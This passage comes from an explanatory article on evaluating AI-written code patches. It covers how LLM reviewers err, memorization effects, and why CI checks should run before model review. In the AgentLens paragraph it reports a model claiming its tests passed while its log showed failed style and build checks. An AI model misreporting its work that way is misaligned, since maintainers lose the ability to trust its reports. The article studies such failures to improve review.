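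At its highest tested effort, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong patches. Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 28 of them at high effort and cost less than a cent per review. The true error rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

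Memorization is a problem here too. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that did not already appear in the issue. Reviews that relied on a remembered fix accepted 71% of wrong patches, while other reviews accepted 46%. Harder patches might explain part of this difference, but it is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that a reviewer who knows the answer will judge better.

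LLM reviewers can also read the record of an agent's work. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) pairs automated checks with written reviews of whole sessions. One set of reviews found that a model had reported passing tests although its log contained failed style and build-rule checks. The team has compared its judges with people only in small, informal trials, so the written reviews are better suited to finding problems than to setting a score.

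### Keeping CI as the first filter

Running the pipeline before any review saves people's time. SWE-Cycle's annotators averaged about one task an hour, while ten minutes on a paid Linux runner costs six cents. Maintainers of real projects also need to save time. Lamb reports that DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Three in four maintainers in a Linux Foundation survey said they used AI tools to help vet submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

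The checks should run before an LLM reviews the patch because reviewers need their results. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo and colleagues gave six models organised notes about each patch but no independent test results. On a small trial set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective patches but also rejected 86% of acceptable ones. Cost is a weaker argument against LLM reviewers, since a review by Haiku is cheaper than the ten-minute run.

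On 122 other cases, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches when given the official test results. Two judged every case correctly. The same tests had defined the right answers, so the result shows that weak reviewers can use reliable test results, but not that they can improve on them. When given static analysis results and model-written tests instead, reviewers still rejected about two thirds of acceptable patches.

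A reviewer placed after the pipeline can remove some of the remaining errors. Suppose the earlier model writes 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, and the pipeline passes all the correct patches and 10 of the wrong ones. If Opus then reviewed the 70 passing patches with the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured, it would accept about 57 correct patches and 5 wrong ones. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 14% to about 7%, but Opus would also reject about three correct patches.

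Under this arrangement, a correct patch that the pipeline has already rejected stays rejected. FrontierCode partly addresses this by having an LLM adapt the tests to details of the patch, such as function names, before running them as usual. A `parse_duration` patch that works without a helper called `split_parts` could then pass. FrontierCode also keeps build, lint and style commands, graded by exit code, but lets maintainers decide which criteria are blockers. Under such a rule, the unused import could lower a working patch's score without reducing it to zero.
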